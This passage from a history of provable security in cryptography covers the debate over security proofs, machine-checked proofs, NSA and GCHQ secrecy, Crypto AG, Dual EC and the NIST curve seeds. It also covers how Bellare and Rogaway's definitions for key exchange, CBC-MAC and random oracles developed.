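Another of their cases concerns how to interpret a theorem. In 2006 Bellare proved a result about NMAC, a method of authenticating messages, and concluded that one version was secure for up to 2⁴⁴ queries. His reduction used the best possible pair of messages for the attack, which must exist but nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out in 2012 that the underlying assumption then had to hold against attacks that also use information nobody knows how to find, and such attacks are much stronger. By their calculation, the theorem guarantees security only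 up to 2²² queries. Bellare replied that he had expected readers to know that this kind of bound allows such attacks.

Koblitz and Menezes also accuse the field of resisting criticism. In *Another Look at Provable Security*, on their website, they complain of attempts to suppress other views "by dominating program committees or editorial boards".

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replied to their first article, calling its claims "utterly wrong" and its outlook reactionary. He argued mainly that an attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer failed to expect. A designer's intuition about normal conditions is therefore a poor guide, and the only safe assumptions about attackers concern their computing power.

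When a scheme with a security proof fails, Goldreich usually blames the definition. If a definition requires only that nobody can recover the key, a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies it. He says that people proved schemes secure under definitions of this kind and blamed the proofs when the schemes were broken.

Goldreich also objects to how Koblitz and Menezes use proofs they accept. They are sometimes willing to trust a scheme that differs slightly from the one a proof covers if it seems just as good. He asks how they can know that leaving out one bit is harmless when the only known proof depends on that bit.

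The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich also dislikes the term "provable security", because he thinks "provable" adds nothing to a claim of security. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole classes of attack and make authors more precise. The Bluetooth case fits both accounts, because the proof was valid but described a different protocol from the one in the devices.

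Koblitz and Menezes are more convincing than Goldreich on errors in proofs. Goldreich answers that mistakes are normal and call for more careful analysis, but he doesn't explain why referees would become more careful. He also asserts that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with definitions and proofs. The history of knapsack encryption makes this plausible, but he gives no figures. His case for keeping proofs is still the stronger one. Iwata and colleagues could test GCM's lemma because the designers had written it down, and an informal argument would have given them much less to check.

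The charge of suppression is harder to assess. The website names no incident, and the Journal of Cryptology, which the IACR publishes, printed their first article. But Goldreich's response might have deterred a critic with less standing than Koblitz.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Because Bellare and Rogaway write games as programs, a computer can in principle check each step. They had hoped from the start for tools that would do this, and Shai Halevi called for one soon after they circulated their paper. In 2006, Blanchet and Pointcheval presented the first automatic method in *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games*. It became CryptoVerif, a program that searches for the sequence of games. EasyCrypt followed in 2011. Its user supplies the games and the main ideas, and the computer checks each step.

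This kind of check catches assumptions that the author didn't notice. One method for verifying a batch of RSA signatures multiplies the signatures together, cubes the product, and compares the result with the product of the messages' hashes. Its proof assumed, without stating it, that all the messages were different, but the definition allowed repeats. An attacker can take a valid signature s on one message, multiply it by the hash h of a second, unsigned message, and add to the batch three copies of the second message, each with the signature 1. Both sides of the comparison gain a factor of h³, so they still match and the unsigned message passes. In a formal proof, the author would have had to state the assumption before the computer accepted the step that used it.

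The early results were less impressive than they sounded. Blanchet and Pointcheval's program appeared to reproduce Bellare and Rogaway's well-known proof for a simple signature scheme. Koblitz and Menezes compared the two and found that the program had formalised an intuitive argument and left out the hard part of the reduction, which is answering the adversary's requests for signatures.

Researchers have since checked harder proofs by machine. Barthe and his co-authors completed one for OAEP in CertiCrypt, the forerunner of EasyCrypt, and illustrated its techniques on the permutation example. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues used CryptoVerif on TLS 1.3, and in 2024 another group used EasyCrypt to prove that ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard, resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. Sefidgar and Bhatt (2025) proved the permutation bound and ElGamal's security in the proof assistant Isabelle.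 Researchers have written libraries of games and adversaries for Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Still, most new cryptography papers in 2025 had only a proof written by hand.

The main obstacle to checking proofs formally has been labour, because a formal proof spells out steps that a person would skip. AI systems can now write long formal proofs, including in Lean, which should make it practical to check far more cryptographic results. The check is equally strict whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. A referee could then read only the scheme, the definition, the assumptions and the theorem. The referee would need to read more carefully if an AI system had also written the definition, since a small mistake there can make a theorem much easier to prove.

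People have also made mistakes of this kind without using AI. According to Barthe and colleagues, an earlier machine-checked proof of the permutation bound covered only adversaries that make no random choices and fix all their queries in advance. The one-bit adversary described above sees the first answer before deciding whether to make a second query, so the proof didn't cover it.

TLS 1.3's option for two parties who already share a key had been through hand-written proofs, an automated analysis and a CryptoVerif proof. In March 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron nevertheless found an attack that makes a device connect to itself but treat the connection as one to the other party. The analyses had not covered the case where one device uses the same key as both client and server.

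Even a long-established definition can mean different things to different people. In 2009 Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz examined chosen-ciphertext security for public-key encryption, then almost twenty years old and perhaps the field's best-known definition. They found that authors had been writing it in several slightly different ways and the differences mattered. A proof checker would have accepted a correct proof for any of these versions, so cryptographers still had to decide which one they wanted.

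## Government secrecy, export controls and the open research field

Referees and critics can check only what authors are free to publish, and in the 1970s cryptographers weren't sure what they were allowed to publish. Since the Second World War, most people who could design or break a serious cipher had worked for intelligence agencies, mainly the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. These agencies read other countries' messages, so they had good reason not to explain what makes a cipher strong.

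### What secret researchers found first

In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ argued in an internal paper that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method nearly the same as RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. GCHQ did not make this work public until December 1997.

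GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead with the idea of public-key encryption and four years ahead with a practical method, but it doesn't seem to have been ahead with definitions. The papers it released describe the idea and the schemes without defining what an eavesdropper must be unable to learn. Cocks's method, like RSA in its original form, would fail Goldwasser and Micali's definition.

The mathematician John Nash, an outsider, came closer in 1955, ten years before complexity theory existed as a field. He wrote to the NSA suggesting that people judge a cipher by how fast the work of finding the key grows as the key gets longer, and he conjectured that this growth is exponential for most sufficiently complicated ciphers. The NSA turned down the machine he proposed, filed his letters and released them in 2012.

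Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether they had security definitions of their own. The agencies choose what to release, and they would have reason to hide a definition that helped them find flaws in other people's ciphers. The little available evidence suggests that the NSA saw no value in the academic definitions. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) quotes an NSA employee's report on the 1992 Eurocrypt conference. The employee noted that nobody had proposed a new cipher or a new attack on an old one, and added, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes." This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the NSA's release in 2001 of an encryption mode that Rogaway broke in a day.

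### DES and its 56-bit key

The first public argument was about the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Horst Feistel of IBM had designed a cipher called Lucifer, which had no obvious market until Lloyds Bank asked IBM in 1971 how to protect its cash dispensers. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) invited companies to propose a cipher for government computers. The first proposals were disappointing, and the NSA began designing its own cipher. Then an NSA official learned that Walter Tuchman's group at IBM was adapting Lucifer, and the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him.

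NSA officials disagreed about whether to help. A good public cipher would protect American communications, but foreign governments could use it too. Some officials saw an advantage in a single standard, because it might drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency fewer to worry about. IBM wanted a 64-bit key for DES, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the 56-bit key was 256 times easier to search for than a 64-bit one.

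Diffie and Hellman thought the DES key was too short. At a meeting that NBS held in August 1976, critics estimated that breaking the cipher would cost about $9 million. Others suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the tables DES uses to scramble bits. IBM withheld some of its design criteria at the NSA's request. A Senate committee investigated and cleared the agency, but few academics were convinced. DES became the official standard in 1977.

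The critics were right about the key, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed in 1998 by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. But they were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different messages, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM then disclosed that the designers had known about the attack in 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. They had kept quiet at the NSA's request, which left academic cryptanalysts without one of their most important tools for about sixteen years.

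### The publication disputes of 1977 to 1981

While people argued about DES, the NSA was looking for ways to keep other research private. In April 1977 two of its officials visited John Pasta, who ran computer research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), to discuss cryptography grants. Pasta let the agency comment on technical merit but refused to give it any control. According to an internal NSA history that Rogaway quotes, the agency's reviewers had already seen the grant application that led to RSA and returned it without comment, because the wording was too general for them to spot the threat.

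That July, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography in Ithaca, New York. He warned that arms-export regulations covered cryptography and that authors might need government approval to publish. Meyer used plain paper and didn't mention his employer, but reporters at Science found out where he worked. He seems to have acted on his own, although his colleagues had discussed the same idea. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers and then presented his students' papers in Ithaca himself to spare the students the legal risk. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA report for several months.

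Bobby Inman became director of the NSA that same month. His lawyers drafted a law that would have let a government board suppress research for up to five years and would have punished offenders with up to five years in prison. Congress showed no interest. A 1951 law, still in force, already allowed the patent office to forbid inventors from disclosing an invention. In 1978 the office issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government lifted the orders within months.

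Inman then tried persuasion. He visited Berkeley, where the faculty were hostile until the vice-chancellor asked what they would do if Inman were telling the truth. With NSF money, the American Council on Education brought the two sides together in a group, which in 1981 proposed that authors could voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. A five-member board, with NSA members in the minority, would advise on the papers. Davida wanted no controls, but Hellman, whom Inman had lobbied privately, voted for the proposal.

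The reviewers asked for few changes, and an author who ignored the system could still publish. The most alarming later incident concerned zero knowledge, one of the definitions in this history. In January 1987 the US Army had the patent office put a secrecy order on an identification scheme based on it. The scheme's inventors, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir, worked in Israel and had already lectured on it. The government withdrew the order within days, with help from the NSA.

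### Crypto AG at CRYPTO '81

The first CRYPTO conference met in August 1981, a few months after the voluntary proposal. IACR's registration list includes three NSA employees, Larry Hatch, Melville Klein and Brian Snow. The programme in IACR's proceedings lists Hatch as discussing an NSA project and Klein as a member of a panel, chaired by Diffie, on how to divide responsibility between national and commercial security.

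The list also includes Kjell-Ove Widman of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. Miller (2020), in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, a Washington Post story reported with German and Swiss broadcasters, revealed that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly owned the company. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) dates the agreement between the two agencies to 1970. Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, with secure models for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest (the full Post story, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*). The CIA and BND recruited Widman in a Munich hotel in 1979 to design weaknesses that the company's own engineers wouldn't notice.

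In the 1960s, an NSA analyst had worked out how to make an electronic machine that seemed to produce endless random characters but repeated itself soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. By the time Widman settled in, the two agencies had a written rule that the weaknesses must be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". Yao's definition of pseudorandom bits, published in 1982, rules out this kind of fraud because it requires the bits to pass every efficient test, not just the usual ones. A customer with Yao's definition still couldn't have proved that a machine was rigged, but would have known that passing the usual tests meant little.

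Another registrant, Mengia Caflisch, appears only as a staff scientist in Zug, the town near Crypto AG's headquarters. She is almost certainly the engineer of that name whom the company hired in 1978 and the NSA considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague found that they could break one of the machines by comparing 100 characters of ciphertext with the original message. She later designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the NSA. The company had built it into 50 machines before executives noticed, and it sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

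Inman knew about Crypto AG while negotiating with the academics, and he told the Post decades later that he had no qualms about it. Some of his officials had advised him to do nothing about academic cryptography, because a public argument might prompt poorer countries to buy better machines. Their division covered most of the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia, and by the early 1980s more than half of its intelligence came through Crypto AG's machines. Hellman and his colleagues accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in their work, but they didn't know that this interest included protecting the intelligence it got from Crypto AG's machines.

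### Export controls

The arms-export rules largely exempted published research, but not products. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the munitions list, so a company needed a licence to export them. A computer that tries a million keys a second can search all 40-bit keys in under 13 days, but would need about 2,300 years to search all 56-bit keys.

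*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) divides the NSA's involvement in private communications into three periods. The agency began to play a role in the 1960s and 1970s, sought control from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, and then fought over exports. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the source code of a cipher, and a federal court ruled the next year that source code is speech. The government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to ordinary trade controls at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most products with keys of any length after a single review.

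Export controls hurt users more than theorists, because theorists could still share definitions abroad in conference papers. Some of the damage remained in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could force many web servers to fall back on 512-bit keys, which software had supported only to comply with the export rules of the 1990s.

### Delay and defiance

Secrecy clearly delayed some results. The public waited six years for the idea of public-key encryption and sixteen for differential cryptanalysis. The evidence that secrecy delayed the definitions is weaker. They needed complexity theory, which academics were developing openly, and Cook's work on NP-completeness came a year after Ellis wrote his 1970 paper. The agencies tried hardest to control publication between 1976 and 1982, but they aren't known to have suppressed any important paper in that period. If GCHQ had published earlier,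 the first definition might have come a few years sooner, but probably not more. Shared-key encryption went longest without a definition, and it seems this was mainly because theorists neglected it.

Neal Koblitz has suggested that the conflict also helped the field, since he regards the founding of CRYPTO as an act of defiance. The threats of 1977 and 1978 plausibly gave researchers a common cause. But the conference also gave NSA employees a talk and a seat on a panel, and the agency's best-known critic had just voted for prepublication review.

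The theorists who wrote the definitions may have been even less defiant. Rogaway told Con Diaz that as a student he had planned to avoid cryptography because it was too close to military and commercial interests. Micali's approach reassured him because it seemed to ignore state and corporate power, or even subvert it. If others felt the same, mathematics united the theorists. The conflict probably mattered more to Diffie, Hellman and David Chaum, who had political reasons for entering the field. It also left a lasting distrust of government standards.

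### Rogaway's case against his own field

After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013, Rogaway argued that the theorists' detachment had been a moral failure. Cryptography determines who can read what, so it affects who has power, and cryptographers had done little to protect ordinary people from surveillance.

His main evidence is a comparison of two papers. In 1981 Chaum proposed a way to hide who is writing to whom. Each message passes through several relays, which each remove a layer of encryption, wait for more messages and send them on in a different order. Goldwasser and Micali published their definition of encryption a year later. By 2015 the two papers had been cited about equally often (4,481 times for Chaum and 3,818 for Goldwasser and Micali). But the ten most-cited papers that cite Chaum shared no publication venue with the ten most-cited that cite Goldwasser and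 Micali. Work on Chaum's problem had moved out of the main cryptography conferences, and the problem didn't get a formal definition until 2003.

Rogaway thinks cryptographers preferred problems that sounded scientific to problems that sounded political. He rejects the explanation that Chaum's problem was harder to formalise, arguing that computing a joint result from secret inputs is harder still, and cryptographers took that up immediately, even before it had definitions or proofs. Ten papers on each side is a small sample, but his counterexample is good.

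He also thinks that definitions can hide who holds power. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address serves as the public key, and a central authority issues everyone's secret keys, so it can read every message. The formal definition represents this authority only as one of the scheme's algorithms, called the private key generator, and a reader can easily forget that somebody has to run it.

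Rogaway's argument about money is weaker. He counted by hand the CRYPTO papers that acknowledged outside US funding. The share that named the Defense Department was below 15 per cent from 2000 to 2010, 25 per cent in 2011, and 65 per cent from 2012 to 2015. He believes sponsors' aims change what researchers study, and he knows of one direct attempt to interfere. In 1996 the NSA tried to stop an NSF grant to him, but the programme manager refused and told him about it. By his figures, though, military funding became common decades after Chaum's problem had left the main conferences, so it can't have caused the split. The military also paid for some of the work on Tor, an anonymity network built on ideas like Chaum's, which Rogaway attributes to conflicting aims within a large government.

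### Dual EC and the seeds of the NIST curves

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly NBS, recommended several random-number generators, including Dual EC, which the NSA designed. Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Adding s copies of a point Q gives a point written sQ, and finding s from Q and sQ is supposed to be infeasible.

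The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From its secret state s, the generator computes sQ and outputs all but 16 bits of the point's x coordinate. It then computes sP, whose x coordinate becomes the next state. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover sQ, and multiply by d. Since

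d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

the result gives the next state and therefore every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at CRYPTO in 2007, but NIST kept the standard. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts how news reports in September 2013 revealed a $250-million-a-year NSA programme that aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems. The reports gave Dual EC as an example, and NIST withdrew it the following year.

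The ordinary security game for a generator does not cover this attack, because its adversary sees only the outputs and had no part in choosing P and Q. Some cryptographers responded by building distrust of the government into their adversary models. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models key exchange with a third participant, Jerry, who chooses the curve and publishes supporting data. The paper works out how much sabotage is possible if Jerry can choose any curve that the public will accept. Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Rogaway had studied a similar attacker in 2014, one who secretly replaces an encryption algorithm with a subverted version. They found that almost all shared-key schemes were vulnerable and that designers could easily avoid the problem.

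People also began to doubt NIST's standard elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says that Dual EC gave them reason to. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, points out that the two cases involve different constants. NIST had published the curves in 2000. The NSA had derived each one by hashing a number called a seed, but it never explained where its seeds came from. Hashing stops a designer from choosing a curve directly, but the designer can still try seeds until one produces a curve with a secret weakness.

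In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the company's AI model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own program and got the same seeds, as described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

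This leaves little room for cheating. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 30 bits. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many choices. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others, although Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this.

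Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2015 that to rig them, the NSA would have had to know of a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than fifteen years. The agency could have prevented the suspicion by publishing its procedure in 2000. By the time people asked, nobody could find the records. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the seeds, remembered hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", to produce them.

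## How practical demand changed the definitions

The intelligence agencies mostly wanted academic cryptographers to publish less, while companies wanted them to solve problems, several of which had no definition yet. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway discovered this when they left MIT for IBM in the early 1990s. Rogaway had expected to spend two or three years bringing theory to practitioners who knew none, but found them working on problems theorists had never heard of.

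Some of their IBM colleagues dealt with this gap through what Bellare and Rogaway called the two-hat approach. A researcher wore the theory hat to write papers for theory or cryptography conferences, then switched to the practice hat and relied on intuition to design or attack real systems as they came up. Bellare and Rogaway objected to the practice hat because wearing it meant no longer defining a problem before trying to solve it.

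They kept that habit, but they took their problems from engineers, built on components that engineers already had, such as DES, and stated their results as explicit formulas. They called this practice-oriented provable security. It sometimes reversed the direction in which theorists built things. Theorists had worked out how to build a block cipher from a one-way function, but when the designers of UNIX needed a one-way function, they built one from a block cipher.

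### Kerberos, a protocol without a stated goal

Rogaway's first problem was Kerberos, the login system from MIT, which IBM and other companies were trying to standardise. Kerberos starts with two parties on a network, such as a workstation and a file server, that share no key with each other but each share a long-lived key with a trusted third party. It gives the two a session key in six messages.

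Kerberos refined a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. They warned that such protocols were "prone to extremely subtle errors", as Bellare and Rogaway recount in *Provably Secure Session Key Distribution*, their 1995 paper on the three-party problem. After that warning, Denning and Sacco found an error in one of Needham and Schroeder's own protocols that let an attacker with an old session key trick a party into accepting the key again.

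Rogaway read everything he could find on Kerberos and never found a statement of its goal. One document, by Bill Bryant, was a play in four scenes. Athena, a system developer, proposes a protocol, Euripides finds flaws in it, and she repairs it. They repeat this until he has no more objections, and the resulting protocol is Kerberos. Bryant meant to explain why each feature was there, but Rogaway thought each repair showed that the designers didn't know what they were trying to achieve.

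On a visit to MIT he raised this with one of the leading developers, who he thinks was Jeff Schiller, though he told Con Diaz he wasn't certain. He argued that encryption was the wrong tool for proving who you are, because a cipher can hide a message perfectly without stopping anyone from changing it. With a one-time pad, for example, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The developer apparently called Micali afterwards to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained.

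Other researchers had been trying to analyze these protocols more rigorously. When Rogaway arrived, the most popular method was BAN logic, which Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham had designed for reasoning about what each party is entitled to believe after each message. It exposed errors in several protocols. But it assumed that encryption was perfect, so a protocol could pass the analysis and still fail with an actual cipher. Most of these researchers didn't attend the main cryptography conferences or call themselves cryptographers.

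### An adversary who runs the network

Bellare and Rogaway found the three-party problem too hard at first and began with two parties who already share a long-lived key. Ray Bird and others at IBM had recently broken protocols of this kind by running several conversations at once and using messages from one in another. They had also proposed a protocol that resisted every such attack they had considered. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (1993), Bellare and Rogaway replied that it is easy to construct an insecure protocol that resists every attack on a given list.

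Their own model gives the adversary control of the network rather than listing attacks. Every message goes to the adversary, which can deliver, alter, delay, replay or discard it. It can also start any number of conversations, and each party's side of a conversation is a separate "instance" with its own memory. The adversary acts by making queries.

| Query | What the adversary gets | What the query represents |
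|---|---|---|
| Send | An instance's reply to a message of the adversary's choice | Control of the network |
| Reveal | The session key that an instance holds | A leaked session key |
| Corrupt | Everything a party knows, and the power to replace its long-lived key | A break-in, or a dishonest party |
| Test | Either an instance's session key or a random one, depending on a coin toss | The challenge |

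The 1993 paper has only Send, Reveal and Test. Bellare and Rogaway added Corrupt in 1995, when they returned to the three-party problem.

The adversary's advantage is how much better than chance the adversary can guess whether Test returned the real key. It could learn the key by using Reveal on the tested instance, or on the instance at the other end of the conversation, which should hold the same key. The definition therefore allows Test only on a "fresh" instance, whose key the adversary has not obtained in either of these ways.

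The 1993 paper uses matching conversations to identify which instance is at the other end. Roughly, two conversations match if each party received exactly what the other sent, in the right order. The paper uses the same idea to define authentication. An adversary can always get two parties to accept each other by passing their messages along unchanged, just as a wire would. A protocol is secure if the adversary has practically no other way to make a party accept.

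Their simplest protocol takes three messages. Alice sends a random number R₁. Bob replies with his own random number R₂ and a tag, which he computes with the shared key from both names and both numbers. Alice checks the tag and sends back a tag on her name and R₂. Suppose the numbers and tags are k bits long and the tags come from a truly random function. An adversary that makes T queries then fools somebody with probability at most T²/2ᵏ. For k = 128 and about a million queries (2²⁰), that is 2⁻⁸⁸. Using a pseudorandom function instead adds to this bound only the adversary's advantage in telling it from a random one.

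Many existing protocols failed the new definition because they used the session key to protect one of the messages that set it up. Suppose the last message carries a tag computed with the new session key. The adversary can compute a tag with the string it got from Test, and if the two tags match, the string is almost certainly the real key. Bellare and Rogaway note that one can construct an application that is safe with a key delivered by hand but unsafe with a key from such a protocol.

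### Rackoff's counterexample and other repairs

The 1995 version made Test the adversary's last query, which is the mistake that Charles Rackoff found. This matters because someone could change a secure protocol so that any instance holding a session key answers "yes" if sent that key, and the changed protocol would still meet the 1995 definition. The adversary has almost no chance of guessing a fresh key before Test.

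Suppose the two parties use the key as a one-time pad to send either "hold" or "sell". An eavesdropper can work out the key that each word would imply, send both candidates to one of the instances, and see which gets a "yes". Once the definition lets the adversary continue after Test, it rules out this protocol, because the adversary can send the instance the string from Test and check for a "yes".

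Rogaway had more regrets about a choice he and Bellare made in 1995, when they replaced matching conversations with a requirement that some efficient rule exist for naming each instance's partner. He disliked this almost immediately, because it was hard to explain and there was no reason to think it was right. By 2000 they had switched to explicit session identifiers, an idea that came out of discussions with Rackoff and Erez Petrank.

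The 1995 paper also dropped authentication as a goal. Engineers usually treated authentication and key distribution as one problem, but Bellare and Rogaway argued that most applications need only the key. From authentication, Alice learns only that Bob was there a moment ago, and he may already have left, whereas a session key protects whatever they send next. Without authentication, their three-party protocol needed one or two fewer messages than comparable ones.

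Neither theorists, who found the problem alien, nor practitioners, who were unused to definitions and proofs, welcomed the work at first. A 1994 survey of the field didn't mention the 1993 paper, and Rogaway thinks it took about ten years for people to understand what he and Bellare had done. In 2001 Canetti and Krawczyk based their own definition of secure key exchange partly on this model, and researchers have since used it to analyse Kerberos itself, as well as SSH and TLS.

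### CBC-MAC and concrete security

Bellare's colleagues in Hawthorne needed to authenticate messages faster than the standard method, CBC-MAC, allowed. CBC-MAC, which banks used widely with DES, produces a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The sender splits the message into m blocks of n bits and encrypts the first. The sender then combines the result with the second block by exclusive-or (written ⊕, which flips a bit of one string wherever the other has a 1), encrypts again, and repeats this through the last block. The final output is the tag.

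Nobody had proved that CBC-MAC was secure, even assuming its block cipher was. Bellare and Rogaway at first thought a proof was impossible, because asymptotic definitions don't apply to a cipher of fixed size. They then realised that they only had to show how much easier the MAC could be to break than the cipher, without declaring either one "secure".

Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000), in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, a paper they first presented in 1994, gave the answer. Suppose an adversary sees the tags of q messages of its choice, each m blocks long, and then tries to forge a tag on a new message of that length. In the form Rogaway later gave, the result is

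chance of forging ≤ advantage against the block cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ.

The block-cipher advantage is measured for an adversary that makes about mq queries and runs slightly longer. The paper writes the last term equivalently as q²m²/2ⁿ⁻¹ and states the bound for distinguishing the tags from random strings. If the tags were random n-bit strings, a forger could only guess, so the bound for forgery is larger by only 1/2ⁿ.

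For AES, n is 128. If the adversary sees 2³⁰ messages (about a billion) of 64 blocks, or one kilobyte, the last term is

2 × (2⁶)² × (2³⁰)² / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁷³/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵,

or about 1 in 36 quadrillion. For DES, with its 64-bit blocks, the same calculation gives 2⁷³/2⁶⁴ = 512. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep the term below one in a thousand, a bank using DES would have to change keys after about 1.5 million messages of 64 blocks. An asymptotic theorem wouldn't have told the bank this.

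The formula separates the number of messages from the adversary's computing time because engineers can control only the number of messages. They can limit a system to authenticating a million messages under one key, but they can't stop an attacker from buying more computers.

The last term comes from collisions, where two of the roughly mq intermediate values are equal. Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot found an attack that exploits these collisions, so part of the loss is real. But the original bound overstated the loss for long messages. *Improved Security Analyses for CBC MACs* (Bellare, Pietrzak and Rogaway, 2005) reduced the term to about 12mq²/2ⁿ, which is eleven times smaller for 64-block messages.

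The theorem requires all messages to have the same length, and CBC-MAC is easy to break without that condition. An attacker who has seen a single tag, T for the one-block message X, can use T as a valid tag for a two-block message that nobody authenticated, X followed by X ⊕ T. Encrypting the first block gives T, XORing T with the second block gives X, and encrypting X gives T again.

### Random oracles

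For some practical problems, no one could prove any efficient solution secure under ordinary assumptions. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway proposed the random-oracle model as a compromise. The designer pretends that everyone, including the adversary, can consult a public random function, proves the scheme secure on that basis, and then replaces the random function with an ordinary hash function. The original security argument for OAEP used this model.

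The replacement step is unproven, since a hash function is a short public program and isn't random. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that the step can fail by constructing a scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

A simplified version of their idea starts with a secure signature scheme and adds a strange rule. If the message is a computer program, the signer runs the program on the program's own text and queries the oracle on the same text. If the two outputs match, the signer reveals the secret key. The rule is harmless with a random oracle because nobody can write a program that predicts a random function. But if the designer replaces the oracle with SHA-3, an attacker can submit the code of SHA-3 as the message and receive the key.

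Rogaway answers that a proof in the random-oracle model is still a proof, and that the standard model is also unrealistic, because it ignores the time real computers take, the power they use and the radiation they emit. He is right that both are models, but an engineer can shield a device that leaks radiation, while the scheme that Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi built is insecure with every hash function. The better defence was that nobody would design such a scheme except to show that this kind of failure is possible.

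In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov weakened that defence by attacking a proof system that nobody had designed to fail. In many proofs, the prover commits to something, the verifier sends a random challenge and the prover answers. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested that the prover could compute the challenge by hashing the commitment and the claim, and so publish the whole proof without interacting with a verifier. Blockchains now use proofs of this kind. The 2025 attack targets a 2015 system for proving that a program produces a particular output, when that system uses this shortcut.

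Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, explains the attack with a simplified proof system in which the prover can cheat if the challenge happens to equal the program's true output. This almost never happens in a live conversation, because the verifier picks the challenge at random after the prover has fixed the program and its inputs. Fiat and Shamir's shortcut computes the challenge with a hash instead, so a cheater can write a program that computes the same hash and outputs the challenge. The cheater also makes the program output "APPLES" whenever the result would be "BANANAS", so it never outputs "BANANAS". The cheater can still produce a valid-looking proof that it did.

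As in the earlier counterexample, the attacker wins by giving the system a copy of its own hash function, which is impossible with a random oracle. The designers of the 2015 system had hinted that Fiat and Shamir's shortcut might be a problem for it, but they hadn't shown an attack. Green calls the attack real but "wildly contrived", since the attacker needs a program written for the purpose. That is less reassuring for a blockchain that lets strangers choose the program than for a blockchain that always runs the same program.

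### Encryption for people who make mistakes

Rogaway co-wrote the 1997 definition of shared-key encryption with three others, but he soon decided it was the wrong target for practical schemes. It covered only privacy, and even the designers of Kerberos had assumed decryption would also reject altered messages. Rogaway admits that in the mid-1990s, if someone had offered a scheme that both kept messages private and rejected altered ones, he might have told them not to call it encryption.

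The 1997 definition also didn't cover data that needs authentication but not secrecy. Routers have to read a message's header to deliver the message, so the sender can't encrypt the header, but the receiver still needs to know that nobody changed it.

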